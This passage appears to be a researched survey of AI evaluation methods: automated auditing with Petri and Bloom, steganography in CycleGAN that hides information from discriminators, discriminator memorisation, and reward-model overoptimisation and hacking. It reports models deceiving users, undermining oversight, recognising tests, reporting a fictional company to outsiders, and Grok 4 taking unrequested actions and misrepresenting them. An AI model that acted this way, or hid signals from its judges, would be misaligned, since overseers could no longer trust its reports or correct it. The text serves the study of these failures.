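2. An auditor model plays the users and invents the documents and software that the target model can use. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.
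3. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user or cooperation with misuse.
4. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the scenario.

Anthropic tested 14 models in 111 scenarios. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Some models deceived users, undermined oversight and helped with harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 had the most worrying rates of deception, mostly in extreme simulated situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best overall results. *Anthropic's Petri 2.0 (2026)* describes a second test with newer models and 181 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best in that test, while Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them.

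An audit can prove that a model behaves badly in a certain scenario, but finding out why takes controlled comparisons. In a case study on whistleblowing, some models found evidence of wrongdoing in a fictional company's files and reported it to outsiders. When Anthropic varied the scenarios, models were more likely to report when they worked autonomously and less likely when the company's leaders were not involved. But some still tried to expose a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the files described the water as safe. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models were partly responding to how the story was structured.

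The auditor can also cause the behaviour it is looking for. In early whistleblowing tests, it sometimes asked the target leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" The target's answer then revealed more about how it follows hints than about what it would do without them. The scores also depend on which scenarios researchers choose, so Anthropic recommends using them to compare models rather than to estimate how often a model misbehaves.

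### How far the judge agrees with people

The results depend on the judge model's scores, and different judges score differently. GPT-5, for example, rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion to Petri that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. To compare model judges with people, the researchers scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand, then had 11 models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next at 0.75. Agreement was closest for transcripts with very low or very high scores.

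This is strong agreement, but 40 transcripts are a small sample. If they are treated as a random sample, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. Gupta and colleagues had also refined their prompts using the mistakes of these two Claude models, which probably favoured those models. The correlation also covers only the scoring, and even a perfect judge can't detect bad behaviour that the auditor never brings out.

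To test Bloom's whole process, researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions in nine cases. The tenth was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. Bloom therefore worked well on faults planted by instruction, but a fault that a model had learned to conceal would be harder to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Anthropic likewise tested its audits on models trained to sabotage the company openly.

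The outcome of a test can depend on the choice of auditor. When GPT-5 audited for one planted oddity, increasing pep, the odd and ordinary models' scores differed by only about one point out of ten, compared with about six points for other auditors. A researcher who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the oddity was absent. Even with a good auditor, finding no cases in 50 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to the kind of scenario tested.

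### Targets that recognise the test

A clean result is also less reassuring if the model detected that it was being tested. Petri's early transcripts contained many clues. Some had dates from before the target's training ended, and the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users do.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios with more concrete detail and added a classifier that prompts the auditor to replace implausible messages. Together, the changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. The rewriting alone reduced it by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. Models may still recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much the changes reduce this.

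For most models, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar after the changes, but several took fewer actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was likely because some models missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now appeared later and among more ordinary material. A model can therefore misbehave less in a more realistic test because it noticed fewer opportunities, not because it is safer.

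Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An add-on called Dish makes audits more realistic by running the target with its real instructions and the software it normally runs in. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, developed with the UK AI Security Institute, now includes more than 170 scenarios.

Keeping such a tool out of training is difficult even for a developer who wants to. Anthropic points out that published tests can end up in the training data of later models, a risk that Bloom reduces by generating new scenarios for each run. Using a tool only for assessment can also affect training. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. If a developer changes its training after a poor audit and repeats this until the score improves, the audit influences the model without supplying a reward. This influence is much weaker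 than that of thousands of gradient updates, but over many versions it could still favour models that pass the audit for the wrong reasons.

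## Does the generator learn the task or hide information?

Supporters of adversarial imitation expect a generator to fool its discriminator by learning the demonstrated task, but its outputs may also carry information that the discriminator does not detect. Training can even reward this. The best-documented case is CycleGAN, which translates one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps.

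### Two translators and two discriminators

The direct way to train such a translator is to show it pairs of images, each a photograph and a map of the same place. For many tasks nobody has such pairs, such as photographs of a horse and a zebra in exactly the same pose. Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues therefore designed CycleGAN to learn from two unpaired collections of images (*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, 2017).

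CycleGAN has two generators. F turns photographs into maps, and G turns maps into photographs. One discriminator compares F's maps with real maps, and another compares G's photographs with real photographs. Training against these discriminators only makes the outputs look like the right kind of image. F could still pass with a convincing map of a different town, or with the same map for every photograph.

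To tie each output to its input, CycleGAN adds a cycle-consistency loss:

L_cyc = E‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + E‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The bars stand for the absolute pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. The first term is small if translating a photograph into a map and back returns the original photograph. Zhu and colleagues compare this to translating a sentence from English to French and back. The cycle loss usually has ten times the weight of the adversarial losses.

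*CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (2024) explains why the cycle loss should help. A translator that invents objects, or gives every input the same output, loses information about the input, so its reconstructions get worse and the loss rises.

The cycle loss is zero only if each photograph has its own map, but many different aerial photographs share the same correct street map. A map shows the outline of a building but not the colour of its roof or the trees beside it, so nobody could tell from the map alone which photograph was the original. The loss still penalises any reconstruction that differs from the original.

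### Roof details from a blank map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs (passes through the data). They then gave it photographs that were not in the training data, including one of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the area as solid grey, yet the second translator restored every dot in its original place. The same thing happened with nearly every aerial photograph, and when they trained CycleGAN on other datasets.

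The grey area was not really uniform. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast within each small neighbourhood of pixels, the generated map showed a fine pattern that a real map did not. To find out whether the second translator relied on this pattern, they added random noise z to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed:

V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

Averaged over 50 photographs, V almost reached its maximum when the noise amplitude was 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image, which is too small a change for people to see. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction, while noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint, fine pattern rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

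Steganography means hiding information inside an output that looks ordinary, and a map has plenty of room for it. A map of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, can hold 196,608 hidden bits if each value encodes one bit by being slightly higher or lower than it should be. That is about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

Chu and colleagues also studied how the pattern represents a single object. They edited a tree onto a grass field and compared the maps generated with and without it. The difference extended far beyond the tree, but the second translator still reconstructed a tree when they masked out the distant pixels, so the spread does not seem essential. They then repeated the edit with a tree in another place. When they added both differences to the original map, the second translator produced a photograph with both trees.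 Adding the difference to an entirely different map did not reliably produce a tree.

### Why both losses reward hiding

Suppose that half the roofs in the photographs have a brightness of 100 and half have a brightness of 140, and that real maps show every roof as 200. The table compares three ways for F to draw a roof.

| Map value for dark and bright roofs | Average reconstruction error | Discriminator |
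|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 20 | Finds no fault |
| 199 and 201 | 0 | Finds no fault, unless it detects a difference of one level |
| 180 and 220 | 0 | Recognises the map as generated |

With the honest map, G has to guess the roof's brightness, and any guess between 100 and 140 is wrong by 20 on average. The cycle loss therefore pushes F to encode the brightness somewhere in the map. The adversarial loss favors encodings that the discriminator does not detect, so the two losses together select the second row.

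G has to magnify a difference of 2 levels in the map twentyfold to produce a difference of 40 in the photograph. It magnifies noise by the same factor, so a random change of 3 levels in the map becomes an error of 60 in the photograph. This is probably why the reconstructions were so fragile.

Chu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a small change to an input so that a network produces a chosen output. They picked a photograph x* and an unrelated map, then used gradient descent to find a map y that minimised

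‖G(y) − x*‖

A faint change to almost any map was enough to make G produce the chosen photograph. The cycle loss has the same form as this attack's objective, except that training adjusts F to produce such maps. Training also adjusts G, and as it continued, smaller changes were enough to produce a given photograph. An ordinary attack leaves the target network fixed, but here training made G easier to attack because that lowered the loss it shares with F.

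A perfect discriminator would detect the pattern, since real maps do not contain it. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019), Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko suggest that discriminators fail in practice partly because they are never given a real and a generated image with the same content. But a better discriminator might only move the information elsewhere. In *Image Disentanglement and Uncooperative Re-Entanglement for High-Fidelity Image-to-Image Translation* (2019), Harley, Wei and colleagues expected a discriminator to eventually learn to reject fine patterns, and the signal to then move into coarser, more meaningful features. They saw signs of this when translating between photographs of a face and computer renderings of it. A real photograph and a generated one looked identical, yet the network translated the real one into a face with a closed mouth and the generated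 one into a face with its mouth wide open.

A generator can also hide information instead of translating at all. *cyclegan deception* (dansuh17, 2019) describes a reimplementation of CycleGAN for photographs and Monet paintings that produced bad style transfers but perfect reconstructions. dansuh17 attributes this to the large weight on the cycle loss. The blog post is only an informal report, but it illustrates why a good reconstruction is poor evidence of a good translation.

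### Taylor's hidden messages and retrodiction

Jessica Taylor had already identified hidden messages as a weakness of adversarial imitation. In her example on Arbital, people always answer with photographs of cat drawings, and an imitator does the same but with messages hidden in the photographs. If the discriminator cannot detect the messages, the imitator scores as well as it would without them.

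The generator in her example has less incentive to hide a message than the one in CycleGAN. The discriminator doesn't penalise the message, but including one doesn't increase the reward. In CycleGAN, a second network reads the message, which lowers the loss for both networks. Chu and colleagues' results therefore show that training can produce a working code when the loss rewards one, not that every generator will hide information.

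Taylor's alternative to a discriminator is retrodiction, which scores an imitator by the log-probability it gives to the human's answer. It is called retrodiction because it must be possible to show in hindsight that the human's answer was likely. Suppose an imitator gives half of its probability to drawings with hidden messages, which people never produce. If it moved that probability to ordinary drawings, in proportion to the probability each already had, every human drawing would become twice as likely and the score would rise by log 2, or 0.693. Retrodiction therefore penalises hidden messages that a discriminator would miss.

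Arbital lists avoiding the steganography problem as an advantage of retrodiction, but retrodiction avoids it only when hidden messages are frequent. An imitator that hides a message in one output in a million loses about a millionth of a point, which is too little for any practical test to detect.

Retrodiction requires estimating the probability that the imitator would produce the human's answer, which can be difficult. An image generator usually starts from random numbers, so the probability of a particular image is a sum over all the random numbers that could have led to it. Importance sampling can estimate this sum by concentrating on the numbers most likely to have produced the image. However, even if an imitator is efficient to run, there may be no efficient way to show that it gives the human's answer a high probability. A language model that answers directly avoids this problem because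 it can compute the probability exactly. The problem returns if the model writes out its reasoning first, as Cai and colleagues found when they trained on finished answers.

The other drawback, as before, is that a low score may mean only that human answers vary a lot. Retrodiction also needs a human answer to each question. For maps, it would need the correct map for each photograph, and CycleGAN was developed because such pairs are often unavailable.

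### Is the impossible requirement to blame?

A 2022 case study by Jan Czechowski, listed on LessWrong's *GAN* page, presents CycleGAN as a small real example of misalignment. The model's designers wanted faithful translations and specified a loss, but the system achieved a low loss in a way they did not want. Czechowski points out that they had asked for something impossible without cheating, and suggests looking for other training tasks that can't be done without cheating.

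This reading is clearly right that the networks needed no intention to deceive anyone. At each training step, the computer works out how the reconstruction error would change if each pixel of the map were slightly brighter or darker, then adjusts F accordingly. If a small change helps G and the discriminator does not detect it, training reinforces it. Neither network needs a model of the discriminator, let alone of the researchers. The case is therefore an example of a badly specified objective, and it gives no evidence about whether a more capable system would deceive people on purpose.

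Hiding can also occur when the task is possible. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate images of one computer-generated actor into images of another. The actions, background, lighting and viewpoint were the same, so each image had one correct counterpart. The reconstructions were still sensitive to faint noise. With training that discouraged hiding, this sensitivity fell from 6.5 to between 1.1 and 2.4, and the translations became more accurate.

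Harley and colleagues found a related failure in a much simpler task. Each example was a pair of random numbers, c and r. One network had to split the pair, and another had to rejoin it. Copying the numbers would have solved the task perfectly, but with ordinary cycle training, the network's version of r had a correlation of only 0.695 with the true r. Longer training did not noticeably improve it.

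An impossible requirement guarantees that an honest translator will have a higher loss than one that hides information. Removing the requirement does not rule out hiding, because the two networks can still learn a private code before they find the honest solution. Checking a training task for impossible requirements would therefore find some of the cases Czechowski is concerned about, but not all.

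### Disrupting the hidden signal

Most remedies damage the map before it reaches G. Bashkirova and colleagues add random noise during training, with a standard deviation of about 8 brightness levels for maps. In the roof example, this makes brightness levels 199 and 201 hard to tell apart. G picks the wrong roof 45% of the time, and its average error is 18, barely better than the 20 it would get from a map with no hidden information.

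However, F could repeat the signal across 400 pixels. The noise then largely averages out, and G is wrong only 0.6% of the time. Noise greatly reduces how much information F can hide, but F can still hide a small amount by repeating it across enough pixels.

Bashkirova and colleagues' second remedy, the guess loss, adds a discriminator that receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and guesses which is the reconstruction. The translators are trained to make it guess wrong. It is not obvious why this should discourage hiding information, since a perfect reconstruction made from hidden information would also fool the new discriminator. In these runs, they also reduced the weight of the cycle loss from 10 to between 1 and 2, which may account for some of the effect.

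To measure hiding, they changed every colour in a generated map to the nearest colour that real maps use, which erases faint patterns, and recorded how much the reconstruction error increased. The table shows this increase, the sensitivity to noise and the translation accuracy for two tasks: labelling the objects in frames from a driving game and turning aerial photographs into maps. Lower is better in the first two columns of results.

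| Task and method | Increase in error | Sensitivity to noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving game, CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 22.6% |
| Driving game, noise | 9.2 | 94 | 24.0% |
| Driving game, guess loss | 11.4 | 213 | 23.7% |
| Maps, CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251 | 23.3% |
| Maps, noise | 12.3 | 222 | 24.2% |
| Maps, guess loss | 7.5 | 235 | 24.1% |

In the driving game, both remedies reduced the dependence on faint patterns. On maps, the increase in error fell by up to two-thirds, but the sensitivity to noise fell by only 6% to 12%. Some of the hidden signal therefore probably survived on maps, the task where Chu and colleagues discovered it. Bashkirova and colleagues also saw that the guess-loss model still hid road markings in the driving game.

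Chu and colleagues had hoped that a network unable to hide information would learn more meaningful translations, but both remedies improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. A network trained on real pairs reached 40.4% in the driving game and 30.1% on maps. Hiding was evidently not the main reason the translations were poor.

Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, removed the faint patterns by placing a noise-removing network between the two translators. According to *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), they kept this network frozen and applied it only when computing the cycle loss. When they turned daytime scenes into night-time ones to train a network that labels objects, their filtered version of CycleGAN produced better training data than the original and two other translation methods.

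*Focus on Content not Noise* uses a simpler filter, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns and discards the fine ones. This improved the training data for a network that finds cell nuclei in microscope images. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, report that hidden signals had largely prevented their image-labelling network from learning, and they too used noise to counter the signals. These results show that hidden signals do practical harm when other networks train on the images. But filtering out fine patterns does not remove signals in coarser features, such as the altered mouths that Harley and colleagues saw.

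### Training the translators not to cooperate

Harley and colleagues try to prevent the code from forming, wherever in the image it might be. In ordinary cycle training, G learns from the maps that F generates, so it learns to interpret their peculiarities. In "uncooperative" training, each translator updates only when its input is real:

1. F turns a real photograph into a map, and G turns the map back into a photograph. Only F updates. G stays frozen, but the gradient still passes through it.
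2. G turns a real map into a photograph, and F turns the photograph back into a map. Only G updates.

In the roof example, every real map has the value 200, so G never learns that 199 means a dark roof, and F gains nothing from writing 199. The method also removes the impossible requirement by giving F a second output, passed directly to G, for details that the map cannot show.

In the test with two random numbers, this change to training raised the correlation from 0.695 to 0.998. The networks were otherwise identical, so this is strong evidence that cooperation caused the failure in that test. On faces, the uncooperative version preserved expressions, whereas CycleGAN sometimes turned a closed mouth into a smile. This comparison is only visual, because there were no correct translations to measure against. On aerial photographs and maps, Harley and colleagues noticed no difference between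 the methods.

The method is also slower than CycleGAN, taking up to 300,000 training steps instead of 100,000. Freezing G also doesn't stop F from learning to exploit G's weaknesses, just as Chu and colleagues used gradient descent to find faint changes that made G produce any photograph they chose. Harley and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the remaining imperfections in their results.

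### Invented and missing tumours

A generated image can look realistic and still misrepresent its subject. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested this on two types of brain scan, which show the same tissue with different contrast. Half of the scans to be translated contained a tumour. The researchers varied the share of target scans with a tumour from 0% to 100% in 11 steps.

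The discriminator makes errors inevitable when the two shares differ. If a share s of the source scans and a larger share t of the target scans contain tumours, the generator can match the target only by adding a tumour to at least

(t − s) / (1 − s)

of the healthy scans. With s = 50% and t = 80%, this is 60% of them. If t is smaller than s, the generator has to remove tumours instead.

Cohen and colleagues trained 33 models, using three methods at each of the 11 tumour shares, and used a separate classifier to detect tumours in 300 translated scans. With CycleGAN, the classifier detected more tumours as their share in the target data rose, even though the test scans stayed the same. A GAN trained on matched pairs was more stable, but its pixel errors still depended on the share of tumours. A network trained on pairs without a discriminator was the most consistent and failed mainly when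 its training data contained no tumours. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the trend and the example images are clear. Cohen and colleagues recommend that doctors not use such translations for diagnosis.

F can remove a tumour from a scan but hide its position in a faint pattern that G uses to restore it. Without that pattern, G would lack the information it needs, so the cycle loss should penalise the removal. This steganography weakens the main argument for cycle consistency, which is that inventing or losing content must raise the loss.

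*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate channel for content that has no counterpart in the other type of image. Aerial photographs, for example, contain no place names. When StegoGAN translates a map into a photograph, a small network sets aside the internal features that represent place names. The system generates the photograph without them and adds noise to destroy any faint pattern in it. It passes the features directly to the network that translates photographs back into maps, which can restore the names without reading a code hidden in the photograph.

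During training, StegoGAN also supplies these features when it translates a photograph into a map. Place names help a map pass the discriminator, and the translator can now include them without inventing any. After training, the translator receives no such features and draws maps without names.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this on maps of France. StegoGAN got 74.8% of pixels within five brightness levels of the true map, compared with 57.6% for CycleGAN. On brain scans, they trained with healthy source scans and target scans, 60% of which had tumours, then tested on 335 healthy brains. CycleGAN marked 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels as tumour and StegoGAN marked 1.1. Because the test included only healthy brains, it measured invented tumours but not whether StegoGAN would preserve a real one. The designers must also choose how strongly to limit the features that the system sets aside, and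 any two collections differ in some way.

### Perfect scores without translation

Even a system with no hidden signal and no invented content can translate every image wrongly. Suppose there are ten faces, and each appears once among the photographs and once among the renderings. F could pair each photograph with a rendering of a different face, using each rendering once, and G could reverse the pairing. The outputs would match the target collection exactly, and every reconstruction would be perfect. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, one-to-one pairings, and only one is right. A May 2026 LessWrong post about CycleGAN by Sathammai Sathappan has the phrase "Perfect Scores, No Translation" in its title.

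In practice, networks tend to learn pairings that change the input only slightly. According to *CycleGAN with Better Cycles*, the translators learn to return their input almost unchanged by the third epoch and start changing its colours by about the tenth. This tendency probably explains why a translated horse usually keeps its pose. It does less to prevent wrong pairings when the correct translation looks very different from the input.

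A few correct pairs help much more. If three of the ten pairs are known, 5,040 possibilities remain, and a network that generalises from those three can rule out most of them. *Music Transcription with (Almost) No Supervision* (Shin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to turn recordings into written music. The training uses cycles between recordings and scores, with a small number of matched pairs and large unmatched collections. The unmatched data produced large gains, especially when there were few pairs.

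Pairs show the network what the output should be but do little to prevent hidden signals. In the roof example, using 199 and 201 as a code adds only one brightness level to the error against the correct map but removes 20 from the reconstruction error.

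## Does the discriminator learn the right distinction?

A discriminator that is otherwise sound can miss a hidden signal, but a discriminator can also fail more basically, by learning something other than the difference its designers intended. The discriminators trained with BigGAN, a large image generator, are a well-known example. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) reports testing them on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They correctly classified more than 98% of the photographs used in training, but only 50% to 55% of validation photographs, which they had never seen. The paper concludes that the discriminators had memorised the training set.

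### Memorisation or a useful signal

The person who started a 2020 LessWrong discussion, *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, was puzzled that the discriminator was right about 50% of the validation photographs. It would be right about almost none of them if it recognised its training photographs and rejected everything else, and about nearly all of them if it had learned what photographs look like. The poster tentatively concluded that the network behaves arbitrarily on images that are neither training photographs nor generator outputs.

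A discriminator that memorises the training photographs can still train a generator that doesn't. One suggested explanation, which is only a guess, is that the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each photograph. The generator moves towards the photographs, and the discriminator keeps pushing it away from smaller and smaller regions. Along the way, the generator learns general features of images, although copying the photographs would satisfy the discriminator best. BigGAN's developers compared generated images with the most similar training photographs and found them visibly different.

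Memorisation is a less convincing explanation for BigGAN's more stable runs on 292 million photographs, because half a million updates of 2,048 images each cover that collection only about 3.5 times. Nobody in the thread knew of a validation test on those runs.

The 50% figure also makes the ImageNet discriminators look worse than they were. Their loss approached zero during training, so they must also have recognised nearly all the generated images, which were new at every step. Suppose a discriminator classifies 50% of unseen photographs as real but only 2% of generated images. On an even mixture, it's right 74% of the time. The test shows that the discriminators overfitted to the real photographs they were trained on, but they may still have learned something general about generated images.

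BigGAN's developers did not regard the memorisation as a failure. In their view, a discriminator's job is to give the generator a useful learning signal, which does not require it to generalise. Weber (2021), in *The Hidden Tasks of Generative Adversarial Networks*, offers some support for this. Let x be a generated image, L the generator's loss and η a small step size. The discriminator's gradient defines a slightly altered image,

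x′ = x − η · ∇L(x)

If L rises by 5 for each level of brightness in a pixel and η is 0.4, a pixel with brightness 100 gets a target of 98. Now train the generator to reproduce x′ by minimising ½‖x − x′‖², with x′ held fixed. The gradient with respect to the generator's parameters θ is

(x − x′) · ∂x/∂θ = η · ∇L(x) · ∂x/∂θ

This is η times the usual GAN gradient, so each generator update is equivalent to fitting a target that the discriminator supplies. The discriminator only needs a good slope near the generator's current outputs, and its output on an unseen photograph has no effect on the update.

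However, the equivalence holds for any discriminator, so it does not show that the targets are good. Weber notes that they resemble adversarial attacks, which can change a classifier's output without visibly changing the image. The argument also covers only the discriminator's role in training the generator. If its scores are used after training, for example to search for harmful replies as Kasmanoff and Zalkikar proposed, the discriminator must work on new examples. According to a reply in the thread, ranking images by discriminator score did not closely match how realistic they were.

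### How much variety satisfies a small discriminator

A discriminator can also be too limited to notice that a generator lacks variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, consider a generator that only ever produces m images, drawn at random from the real distribution. They prove that, with very high probability, no discriminator with p parameters can gain an advantage of more than ε over guessing if

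m ≥ c · p · Δ² · log(L · L_φ · p/ε) / ε²

Here c is a constant and Δ limits the size of the terms in the objective. L limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its parameters, and L_φ limits how fast the objective changes with that output.

A simplified version shows where the bound comes from. Suppose a discriminator outputs a number between 0 and 1, and each of its p parameters can take k values. There are then kᵖ possible discriminators. For any one of them, the average score over m random images differs from the true average by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2mε²). The probability that this happens for at least one discriminator is at most kᵖ times as large, which becomes negligible once m is somewhat larger than

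p · log k / (2ε²)

With a million parameters, 1,000 possible values for each and ε = 0.1, this is about 345 million images. Halving ε raises it to 1.4 billion. Both numbers are large, but they depend only on the discriminator and not on how many different photographs could exist. The generator need not be copying its training data. Training on more real photographs does not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

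The theorem proves that a discriminator could fail to detect a generator's limited variety. It doesn't prove that training will produce such a generator, but Arora and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Arora and Zhang that found limited variety in practice. They also suggest training several generators and discriminators together. On CIFAR-10, five of each reached an Inception Score of 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single pair and 7.34 for a single pair with about five times as many parameters.

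A small discriminator also has an advantage, because the same theorem guarantees that its measurements on the training data will be close to those on new data. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) explains that the set of available discriminators must be varied enough to tell different distributions apart, but small enough for their measurements to generalise. It argues that several GAN methods already achieve both. In the simplified calculation, however, ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs would guarantee generalisation only for a discriminator with about 3,800 parameters. Practical discriminators are far larger, so the theorem does not rule out the kind of memorisation seen in BigGAN's.

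### Optimising against a frozen reward model

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. They usually freeze the reward model before they train the language model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as the language model continues to optimise the frozen model's score.

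Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and checked them with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

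They tested reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the change in the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the improvement has disappeared.

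Random errors in the proxy can explain only part of this. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then true quality rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. Since it still rises, the decline must have another cause, such as errors that grow as answers become more unusual.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and did not improve the score at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

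The same problem still appears in research from 2026. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its formula for how performance depends on optimisation and preference data explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model that scores the generator's compressed internal representation of a video. The generator exploited the reward model within a few hundred updates, about as many as Ye and colleagues' language model needed to exploit a frozen discriminator.

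### Updating the judge

The obvious remedy is to keep training the judge on the policy's latest outputs, as *CoRe* does. How well this works depends on where the labels come from. An imitation discriminator needs no new human judgements, but it learns to tell who produced an answer, which may not show whether the answer is good. A reward model needs a person or a suitable rule to compare the new answers.

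Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured the effect of updating the discriminator on school mathematics problems with known answers. Their discriminator was a verifier trained to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In one experiment, they used the verifier's score as the policy's only reward and trained the policy until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. They then added correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run to the verifier's training data, trained a new verifier, and started again.

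Later verifiers generally withstood more training steps before the policy's accuracy collapsed, and some withstood all 8,000 steps of the test. But verifiers of one size became less robust again in some later rounds, and robustness to attackers with different rewards increased only in some cases. Updating the verifier clearly helped, but Kirchner and colleagues could tell it which of the new solutions were correct.

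*Cooper* (2025) also updates the policy and reward model together, and combines the learned reward with rules that check answers precisely. This combination performed significantly better than either reward alone. However, updating the reward model still requires an outside language model, whose mistakes could enter the training data.

Training a discriminator alongside the policy can make learning less stable. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) ran into this problem when training a policy to add chords to live music, with a discriminator that rewards chords resembling those in real music. It therefore updates the discriminator only once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps, and then adjusts the schedule according to how training is going.

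An updated judge can also stop recognising old flaws, as Pathak and Dufour found. A replay buffer reduces this risk, and Kirchner and colleagues likewise train each verifier on solutions from all previous rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that updating judges reduces the problems of a fixed one, but warns that the policy and judge may settle on a new, concealed form of reward hacking. Both could then appear stable while the answers remained bad.

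### Attacking the reward model first

Another option is to find the reward model's weaknesses before the policy does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate attacker for this purpose. Let R₁(y) be the score that the target reward model gives to answer y, and R₂(y) the score from a second reward model. The method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

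1. Train the attacker by reinforcement learning to maximise R₁(y) − λR₂(y), where λ is usually greater than 1. Answers that R₁ scores no higher than the starting policy's average get a lower reward.
2. Keep the answers that R₁ rates above that average but on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and label the ordinary answer as better.
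4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.

The labels in step 3 take no extra work to produce, but they rely on the assumption that strong disagreement is a sign of a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues checked this with a gold model. Among ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). Among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. The assumption is reasonable for extreme cases but not for answers in general.

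Before the reward model was retrained, every attack on the test prompts in this setup produced an answer that the reward model rated above average but the gold model placed in the bottom 5%. A policy that was trained too long on the reward produced such answers only 1.3% of the time. The attacker, which started as an 8-billion-parameter model, also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest of which had 340 billion parameters. Some of these reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

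After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. According to Bukharin and colleagues, policies could then train for three times as many steps before they showed reward hacking. This is a substantial improvement, but it only delays reward hacking. The attacker also misses flaws that the two reward models share, because it gets little reward for finding them. In the test with the gold model, the two had learned from the same comparisons in a different order, and Pathak and Dufour's results suggest that networks this similar may well share flaws.

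### Informing the judge with arguments

Jessica Taylor had argued that a discriminator may need to be about as capable as the model it judges, and in 2016 proposed giving the discriminator arguments to help it judge. A discriminator can often check a specific claim that it could not have found alone. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, one of them wrong, and the discriminator has time to check five. If it chooses them at random, it finds the error 25% of the time. If an opposing model points out the wrong step, the discriminator only has to check that one. A false accusation uses up one check. But the argument doesn't help if the discriminator cannot follow the disputed step, and a persuasive false argument could make its verdict worse.

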